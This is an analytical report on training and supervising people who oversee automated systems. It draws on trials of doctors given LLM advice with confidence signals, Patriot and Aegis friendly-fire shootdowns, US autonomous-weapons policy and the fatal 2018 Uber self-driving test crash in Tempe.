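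According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that level but below 100%, and green if it is exactly 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 85% and 80% would average about 87% and produce a red light, while ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% would average 99% and produce an orange light. A standard safety warning appears even with a green light.

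Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or quite large. Every doctor with the nudge saw both the anchor and the light, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Besides prompting doctors to be careful, the light gave them information from two other models that the control group did not have, and some of the gain may have come from this.

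The 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong advice, and Qazi and colleagues' summary of the results does not give the two effects separately. The separate effects matter more to a deployer than the average, because a real system is seldom wrong half the time. A red light on a correct recommendation could lead a doctor to reject it. The table below shows what different invented effects, all of which would produce the trial's result, would mean for a system that is wrong in 5% of cases.

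| Effect on cases with wrong advice | Effect on cases with right advice | Average when half the advice is wrong | Average when 5% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +10.2 points | +5.0 points | +7.6 | +5.3 |
| +19.2 points | −4.0 points | +7.6 | −2.8 |

In the last row, the signal that best protects doctors against errors makes them worse on average in daily use. It might still be worth having if the errors it stops are deadly, but the hospital would need to know what it was giving up. The researchers planned to compare the nudge's effect across the colours, which would help to fill in the table.

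Reassuring signals carry the opposite risk, that doctors will accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly by themselves and 82.6% with a model's help. When the model's answer came with a citation that seemed to support it, doctors adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The study did not assign supporting citations at random, so other features of those answers may have contributed to these differences. Still, a green light on a wrong recommendation could plausibly make doctors less likely to resist it.

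How often that would happen depends on where the errors come from. The researchers inserted the errors in the trial, and a model rating a recommendation has some chance of spotting a flaw someone else introduced, but in a clinic the errors would be the model's own. GPT-5.1 is also one of the three raters, and models trained on similar material may miss the same errors. A mistake that all three models make would get a high rating, so the light would be least useful for the errors that are hardest to catch.

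Nudges also tend to have smaller effects outside research settings. Nordic Global's *You can't nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem*, a consultancy's article in favour of training, cites an analysis of 126 trials by the two largest US nudge units. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. The 126 trials covered many kinds of nudge, so the ratio does not apply directly to traffic lights on AI advice. The same article reports that clinicians override 55% to 98% of certain computer alerts, so a doctor who sees an orange light on nearly every case may soon stop noticing it.

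### Written cases, small groups and older models

All three trials used written cases in which someone had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic has to gather those facts and may notice something that never reaches the model, which could make wrong advice easier to catch. But clinic doctors also have interruptions and queues, and a participant in a supervised session has good reason to be careful.

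The groups were small, and one research team ran all three trials in one country. Scores from different trials are also hard to compare. Doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% in the first trial, while those given error-free advice in the second averaged 84.9% after a course of the same length. The second trial may have had easier cases, or its ready-made recommendations may have helped because doctors didn't have to write their own prompts. For the same reason, although doctors given flawed advice in the second trial scored 73.3% and unaided doctors in the first scored 42.6%, the gap is not good evidence that flawed AI advice is better than none.

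Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), an evaluation of a clinical AI product on 150 primary-care cases, also tested several general models. The best of them, Opus, was rated poor or very poor on 4.7% of cases, compared with 20.7% for physicians. At Opus's rate, a doctor would see about one bad answer in 20, compared with three in six in the Lahore trials.

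Since operators tend to relax when errors are rare, the loss per error could be larger than the Lahore figures suggest. Each trial tested its doctors in a single session, so none shows how much of the course the doctors would still apply a year later.

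## The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems: crew training and doctrine

The Lahore trials each lasted about 75 minutes, whereas the US Army has operated the Patriot air defence system since 1984, long enough to show how training and rules change as an organisation gets used to a machine. Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, and can do so without waiting for a person to act. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The general in charge of Army air defence then asked for a study of how the Army had got into that position. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, took part in the study and continued to write about the system until 2017.

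### Two modes of fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control van and several launchers. The radar detects an object, the computer classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile, and a crew in the van watches the result on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

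The modes differ most when the operator does nothing. An operator who is distracted, unsure or slow holds back a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled the battle. This was reasonable in a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error was worth taking. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse, but its designers still adapted Safeguard's logic, partly because it was available.

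In studies before Patriot entered service, Hawley and others found this logic too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision short of stopping it. Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal mode, but the first official guidance was not to use it. The Army reserved it for Cold War emergencies.

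### How the guidance changed after 1991

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step of the engagement, so crews switched the system to automatic mode. The number of Scuds they hit is disputed, but the Army regarded the system as a triumph. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down.

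Hawley thought the Army drew the wrong lesson. In 1992 he wrote a paper applying existing research on people and automation to air defence, and he urged the Army's system and training developers, without success, to be cautious about automatic mode. Over the following years the Army put less experienced people in its crews and gave them less training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 the Army's official guidance had made automatic engagement the default. The Army's stated reason was the short time available for decisions about ballistic missiles.

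That reason was sound for ballistic missiles, and Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot. The danger came from other objects that the computer misclassified as missiles. A series of Army tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the developers didn't fully fix the problem in later software, and the information never reached operator training. MANPRINT was the Army's programme for fitting systems to the soldiers who use them. Its assessors often dismissed signs of trouble as training issues to be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

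### Eleven engagements in Iraq

US Patriot units engaged eleven targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles, but the other two targets were friendly aircraft. The Army called the resulting 18% error rate unacceptable. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could lie anywhere between about 2% and 52%, assuming the engagements were independent trials.

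A classifier that is right about friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time can still produce the 18% share of wrong targets recorded in 2003, because friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. In an invented example, friendly aircraft cross a radar's view 20,000 times during a campaign, and the computer misclassifies one in 10,000 of them as a missile. The enemy fires nine missiles, and the computer classifies them all correctly. It therefore presents eleven targets, two of which are friendly. An operator who has watched it be right thousands of times has little reason to expect the next target to be one of the two.

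The first aircraft was a British Tornado. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery appeared to be under attack. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had less than ten seconds to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. The aircraft's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and the battery lacked equipment that might have prevented the mistake, according to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

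An operator, rather than automatic mode, may have been responsible for the shot at the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a wrongly identified target. Hawley writes that the battery that shot down the second aircraft was in automatic mode, so the confirmed target was probably the Tornado. If so, the operator made a commission error, in the terms used for the Berlin experiments, and the requirement for human approval did not protect the aircraft's crew.

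After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned them to ready. An automatic launch now had three conditions:

**launch = automatic mode on + object classified as a threat + launcher ready**

The workaround made the state of the launchers the only remaining barrier. But "ready" also had the ordinary meaning of preparing in case a shot was needed.

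Some time later, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to find, but its own seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, and the pilot died.

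Commanders had added the standby rule during the war as a sensible precaution, but it changed what a familiar order did. To learn this, a crew would have needed to practise under the new rule, or at least have someone explain the change to them. Any deployer that adds a manual check to an automated process without working out what else the check controls faces the same problem.

### What crews had practised

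Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how to make operators vigilant at the right time. The team interviewed staff, watched training and read the official inquiry reports. It found that the immediate problem was in the control van, but traced the causes to years of earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

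Patriot's design was an example of what Parasuraman and Riley call automation abuse. Its designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators. Nobody had worked out exactly what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train operators for them.

The training that crews did receive resembled the training for setting up the equipment. They rehearsed fixed sequences until they got them right, and the Army assessed them on these. An official board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement. Crews that did the drills well believed they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders. The culture around them favoured "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

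The Patriot crews had not learned that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile, and they had not practised questioning a classification, working through a confusing picture or overruling the system. Hawley compares such crews to the software they supervised, because both handled expected situations and failed in unusual ones. A person who fails in the same circumstances as the computer adds little protection.

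The Army made matters worse by often assigning inexperienced people to the two places that mattered most for a decision to fire, the battery's control van and the battalion's coordination centre. Hawley concluded that an automated system run by "an inadequately trained crew is a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to.

### The reprimand

An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. The board found there was enough evidence at the time to abort it.

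Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and reflected hindsight bias, because the board knew the target was an F/A-18 and could pick out the evidence for that. He doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit, since as far as they could tell they were shooting at a ballistic missile. He argued that in both incidents the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged it.

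Punishing one officer would have left the next one with the same training and the same ambiguous order. An official board had said that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and the Army had set that standard. Even so, an officer with authority over a lethal weapon can fairly be expected to know which mode it is in, and an army that never holds individuals responsible may end up with less careful crews.

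### What Hawley recommended

The team reported to Vane in October 2004. It recommended that the Army redesign its automation and chain of command so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire. It also recommended that the Army reconsider how much expertise the job required.

Hawley chose the word "expertise" because he didn't think more hours of the same training would help. He wanted crews to practise hard cases repeatedly, with feedback and with experienced operators as teachers. They would learn where the system was reliable and where it needed closer scrutiny, and build their trust gradually from that experience. A month later, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, made a similar proposal for complex training scenarios containing surprises.

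Research on expertise suggested that operators needed several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army's personnel system kept moving them to new assignments. Some of this turnover came from fighting two wars at once, and much of it from routine administration. A unit can train its operators well and still have few experts if they leave as soon as they have learned the job.

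### What the Army changed by 2017

The first response came from the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units and forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can arrive before anyone obtains permission, so Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from combat. The restriction did no harm only because, by luck, no more missiles came. Within weeks, an organisation that had relied too much on the system had adopted a rule that would have stopped it from using the system when the system was right. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

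In 2005 and 2006 the Army prepared and ran a test of new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. It also tried out a larger command post, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser, because it had implicitly accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough. The test unit completed its scheduled training but did not reach the required performance. During the test, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the software required more skill from operators than the current training standard provided. The request to release the software mostly left out these problems.

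Hawley described the next stage in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army had added a control called Weapon Safe, which required operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It served the same purpose as the standby workaround without limiting the launchers' readiness. Hawley's team had also built a demonstration course that followed his recommendations, with expert instructors and repeated practice, and tried it with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, with positive results. Units could then obtain the course's training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt its teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part.

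Organisations can adopt equipment more easily than a method of teaching, because equipment has a price and a delivery date and does not require them to change how instructors work or how long soldiers stay in a post. After the most recent test before Hawley's article, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing was still warning that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

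By 2017 the Army had accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, which Hawley thought was perhaps the most important change. It had also added oversight to the chain of command. Trainees now faced incidents similar to those of 2003 and learned how to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, the new material was mostly added to the old courses, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. In tests, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

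That last result fits the Berlin experiments, in which students improved only at catching the kind of failure they had already encountered. Training crews on failures from past accidents is useful, but the Army's experience suggests that training also needs to include the surprises the Defense Science Board asked for.

### How far training could have helped

Hawley is the main source for most of this history, and he isn't neutral. He warned the Army in 1992 and was later proved right, and people remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't. The official inquiries support his main point, since an Army board, the Defense Science Board and the Pentagon's testing office all found fault with operator training or expertise. But this evidence isn't experimental, and nobody knows whether a better-trained crew would have held fire on the Tornado if they had less than ten seconds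 to decide and their battery seemed to be under attack.

Hawley is less hopeful about training than his recommendations imply. He wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. Like Bainbridge, he doubted that people can monitor a machine well for long, and he called it unreasonable to expect them to supervise such a weapon reliably.

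The recommendations make sense if training is one protection among several. Weapon Safe changed what happens when an operator does nothing. The larger command post was meant to give decision-makers a better understanding of the situation. Both changes required new training, and Hawley's team was mildly surprised by how much.

### Aegis and the Navy's approach

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the US Navy's ship-based Aegis system because the two do very similar jobs, but the services organised their crews differently.

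| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an object on radar | The crew, or one automatic identification mode | The crew, or up to three automatic rules that work separately or together |
| Pick out threats for a person to engage | Semi-automatic mode | A setting called Auto SM |
| Fire unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | A setting called Auto-Special, for threats that meet set conditions |

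The Navy calls these automatic rules doctrine. In most military writing, doctrine means general guidance on how to fight, but an Aegis doctrine is an instruction that the ship's computer carries out. One doctrine might query the transponder of every aircraft in a given area, and another might remove tracks that match the pattern of bad weather. The ship's commander decides which rules are active, so the commander can automate the removal of clutter from the screens and leave every decision to fire to people. As Hawley describes it, Patriot's automatic mode gave its operators much less choice.

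The two systems are also staffed differently. On Aegis, several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help to identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues count training and certification among the choices through which an organisation biases how its machines are used. In their view, the Army's choices favoured relying on the system, while the Navy's favoured human judgement.

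A 1991 Navy training manual told sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe might well be malfunctioning, and that their training would never end. If an aircraft gave no correct response and time was short, they were to assume it was an enemy. Doubt about the equipment therefore didn't necessarily make a crew slower to fire. The rule would also have endangered an aircraft with a broken transponder, such as the Tornado in 2003.

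### Iran Air 655

In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after mistaking the airliner for a fighter. Nearly 300 people died.

Aegis had worked correctly. According to Kahn and colleagues, its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack. The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and there had been intelligence warnings of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*.

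In the terms of Lee and See's tradition, the Patriot crews over-relied on their system when they accepted a wrong classification, and the *Vincennes* crew under-relied on theirs when they failed to take in correct information. An organisation that puts people in charge of the decision accepts the risk of the errors people make when they are frightened and expecting an attack.

It is less clear that the Navy's training caused the error. Kahn and colleagues present the case as evidence that people trained to be sceptical of a system can misjudge it. But the manual they quote appeared three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. Stress and expectation could explain the misreading without any distrust of Aegis. The sailors may have made the same mistake as the Berlin students, who opened the right readings but then remembered values that fitted what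 they already believed.

The Army also missed a chance to learn from the case. Human factors specialists discussed it widely, and Patriot's operation had much in common with that of the *Vincennes*. When Hawley's team reviewed some 20 years of MANPRINT documents on Patriot, it found no mention of the incident.

Even a service with a demanding doctrine can deploy a crew that it has not had time to prepare. In December 2024, the crew of the USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both aviators ejected safely. The Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the shootdown (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

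None of this shows which service's approach is safer. The two systems work in different places against different mixes of traffic, and a fair comparison would need the number of friendly and civilian aircraft that each system's crews correctly left alone.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, local time, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six aircrew ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, gave this account in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), adding that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

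Early reports disagreed about what shot down the three US F-15Es. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet, while New Lines Magazine wrote that most opinion blamed a Patriot battery. US Central Command declined to comment during its investigation. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service figures listed all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses in September.

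Official findings have established that the incident was friendly fire by Kuwaiti forces, but they have not publicly settled which weapon was used or what caused it. It would be a mistake to count it as another Patriot failure, because a pilot may have fired, in which case the incident has little to do with the supervision of an automated battery.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a reissue of the 2012 Directive 3000.09, sets policy for weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. It requires the armed services to establish and periodically review training and doctrine for these weapons, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions.

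The directive also requires equipment to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand, including which actions the system will perform and which are left to them. The equipment must give clear feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A battery that met these requirements in 2003 would have made it harder for a tactical director to forget that "ready" meant the system would fire.

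The central requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), that phrase has lacked a clear definition. Hawley writes that for roughly 20 years, systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined either. Developers and commanders said they met the requirement even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. A rule that requires trained operators has the same weakness if the service that trains them also decides what counts as trained.

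On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, so that it keeps pace with AI (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as of early December the status of the new version is unclear.

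In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's existing review process into statute. It would require that operators can supervise a weapon, receive adequate monitoring data, intervene and take manual control. It would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but this would help only if trainers had to use it. The Army had heard of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and its tests kept producing misclassifications, but none of this reached the people who trained the crews of 2003.

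## The Uber test car in Tempe: supervising an automated vehicle alone

Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who had never learned that their system could mistake one object for another, the operators of Uber's self-driving test cars were taught that the software made mistakes, and they practised taking over. One of these operators, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in a test car in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

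### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. While the system drove, the operator had to watch the road, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

About six seconds before the impact, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and kept looking there for about five seconds. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

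| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the driving system did | Operator's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as "other" and predicted she would stay still | Down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclassified her as a vehicle | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between "vehicle" and "other" | Down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle | Down |
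| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, registered an emergency and held back braking for one second | Down, then up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control when Vasquez turned the wheel | Road |

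The car slowed slightly in the last seconds because it was approaching a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified the object. It therefore predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely saw people do this. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

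### Two braking systems that did not brake

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

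When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake on that road at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which would stop it in about 68 feet if the brakes reached full force instantly. Real brakes take a moment, but immediate full braking would at least have made the impact much slower. Uber capped automatic braking at 0.71 times gravity, which would have required about 88 feet to stop, more than the distance available, so under Uber's rules the system did not brake hard.

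The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, a British research centre found on a closed track that a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, while Vasquez was looking down.

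### Three weeks of training and 73 runs

Uber's course lasted at least three weeks. Trainees first learned the company's rules, including a ban on phones, and then practised on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. They learned the system's limits and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the final week, a mentor accompanied them on public roads and decided whether they were ready. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the trainers also programmed the cars to make mistakes and removed recruits who erred.

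Vasquez had therefore been exposed to failures as well as warned, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but based it on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which shows how well someone watches the road.

Vasquez could still do what the course had taught. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But as Herzberg approached, the system gave no alert until it was too late, so Vasquez made an omission error.

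After so much repetition, Vasquez had little reason to expect such a failure. On her first loop that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. At 45 mph, a car covers about a third of a mile in that time. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the console, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. An operator who repeatedly looks away without consequence learns to treat it as safe, even if she can still recite the rule against it. This is the first of the two feedback loops that Reichenbach and colleagues described.

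Uber's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times. If a failure like this one happened once in 50,000 runs, an operator who made 73 runs would have about a one-in-700 chance of encountering it. A single crash can't establish the rate, and attentive operators may have prevented others, so dangerous failures were probably more common than that. But in training, operators faced several failures in a week while an assessor watched, and nothing in months of solo night shifts resembled those conditions.

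Other operators told Wired that they too had found it easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars often behaved wildly. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. The in-car video showed that he had kept typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember. If operators can't remember their own lapses, a company that relies on self-reports will miss many of them.

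However, Vasquez put the phone in the console before she left the garage, and the show began a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift out of boredom. Months of uneventful driving may explain why watching a show seemed safe to her.

### From two people to one

When Vasquez started training, each car carried two people. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, and the other used a laptop to monitor the car's path and record anything unusual. In a good pair, according to Wired, the driver called out each cyclist, pedestrian or stop sign before the partner confirmed whether the system had detected it.

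In September and October 2017 Uber combined the two jobs. A dashboard tablet had made recording simpler, and the company told the NTSB that the change let it put more cars on the road. Some staff heard that the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies. At the time, General Motors' Cruise still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Jonathan Barentine, who trained Uber's operators in Tempe, said a solo driver would typically test only more mature software, and that his colleagues who worked in training were "very uneasy".

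How much a second person adds depends on whether the two lapse at the same moments. If each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. Real pairs are not independent, since they may distract each other with conversation, or each may leave the watching to the other. But a colleague in the next seat also makes it harder to pick up a phone. Caplinger and another operator whom Uber fired for taking a photo both said they would not have done it with a partner in the car. They had an obvious reason to say so, and nobody has tested the claim in a trial.

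Under Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, a company testing above 25 mph needs either two operators or one with enhanced training. State officials said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. When the NTSB reported in late 2019, every company testing in the state used two operators.

### Cameras without reviewers, rules without a system

Every Uber test car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Vasquez's supervisor told investigators he had never reviewed hers. Another supervisor said the company didn't want operators to feel spied on. If Vasquez behaved on earlier shifts as she did on her last, a few minutes of footage chosen at random would probably have revealed it.

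Uber knew that operators were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them on video, retrained nine and fired nine. Because it checked so little, the true number was probably higher. The period includes months with two people in the car and months with one, so we can't tell from the total whether switching to one person increased phone use.

The NTSB traced these gaps to the lack of a safety management system, which is a formal, organisation-wide way of finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Aviation uses the idea widely. It has four components:

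| Component | Purpose | What Uber's unit had before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods and who is responsible | No formal safety plan; the head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in the field |
| Safety risk management | Decides which controls the risks require | Volvo's emergency braking off and the second operator gone, without adequate replacements |
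| Safety assurance | Keeps checking that the controls work | Cameras in the cars, but infrequent reviews |
| Safety promotion | Spreads safe practice through training and communication | A training course, and a phone ban inside a general booklet that nobody signed separately |

Each of Uber's decisions had a reason. The radars did interfere with each other, false alarms were a problem, and the tablet did make recording easier. But each decision left more of the work to the operator, and the company had no adequate process for assessing the decisions' combined effect.

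*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes an 890-word email that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, sent to Uber executives and lawyers days before the crash. Miller urged them to put a second operator back in every car and to reduce the size of the fleet. A safety management system would have required somebody to assess that warning, but only if Uber had put the system into practice. Uber had a drug-testing policy, yet it did not test Vasquez before she started, during her employment or after the crash.

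### Who was responsible

Prosecutors charged only the operator. The Yavapai County prosecutor took the case because Maricopa County's office had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 the prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the office gave no reasons for this finding. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

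There is a good argument for holding Vasquez responsible. Watching the road was her main task, and she knew that the company banned phones because they put people at risk. Police calculated that an operator watching the road could have stopped the car more than 42 feet short of Herzberg. Vasquez told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records show no interaction at that time. Other operators did the same tedious work, and several who spoke to Wired took pride in preventing crashes. If boredom excused such conduct, a human supervisor would offer the public little protection.

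The argument against Uber starts with the claim that the lapse was predictable. Decades of research had shown that people monitor reliable machines badly. In 2013, Google had its own employees supervise self-driving cars, but stopped within weeks after some of them fell asleep during highway drives. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone and had already caught 18 using phones, so it should have expected that on some nights one of them would be looking away. Yet it built a car that relied on the operator to act in an emergency. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

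The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's light regulation and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. By law, the agency does not assign blame, so its ranking of causes does not establish who deserved punishment.

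Hawley's objection to reprimanding the Patriot officer only partly fits this case, because the officer followed Army training, while Vasquez broke Uber's rules. Her guilt does not reduce Uber's responsibility, though. Firing or prosecuting her would have left every other operator alone in the same kind of car with the same brakes. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and lost its permission to test in Arizona, but the people who removed the second operator faced no charges, even though their decision affected every trip.

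### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It again put two people in each car, and required them to complete at least 30 hours of instruction before operating it and to recertify every year. The course now covered distraction, fatigue and how the two should communicate. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, where it had previously allowed up to ten hours of driving.

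When a driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. This was a large improvement on video that nobody watched, although a camera that tracks where people look can't measure what they take in.

Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and let its own system brake to soften an impact. It set up a separate safety department, had each operator sign the phone policy, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It expected its safety management system to take until 2024 to complete. According to Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. Because Uber changed the software, staffing, speed and monitoring together, no one could have told from its later record how much the better training contributed.

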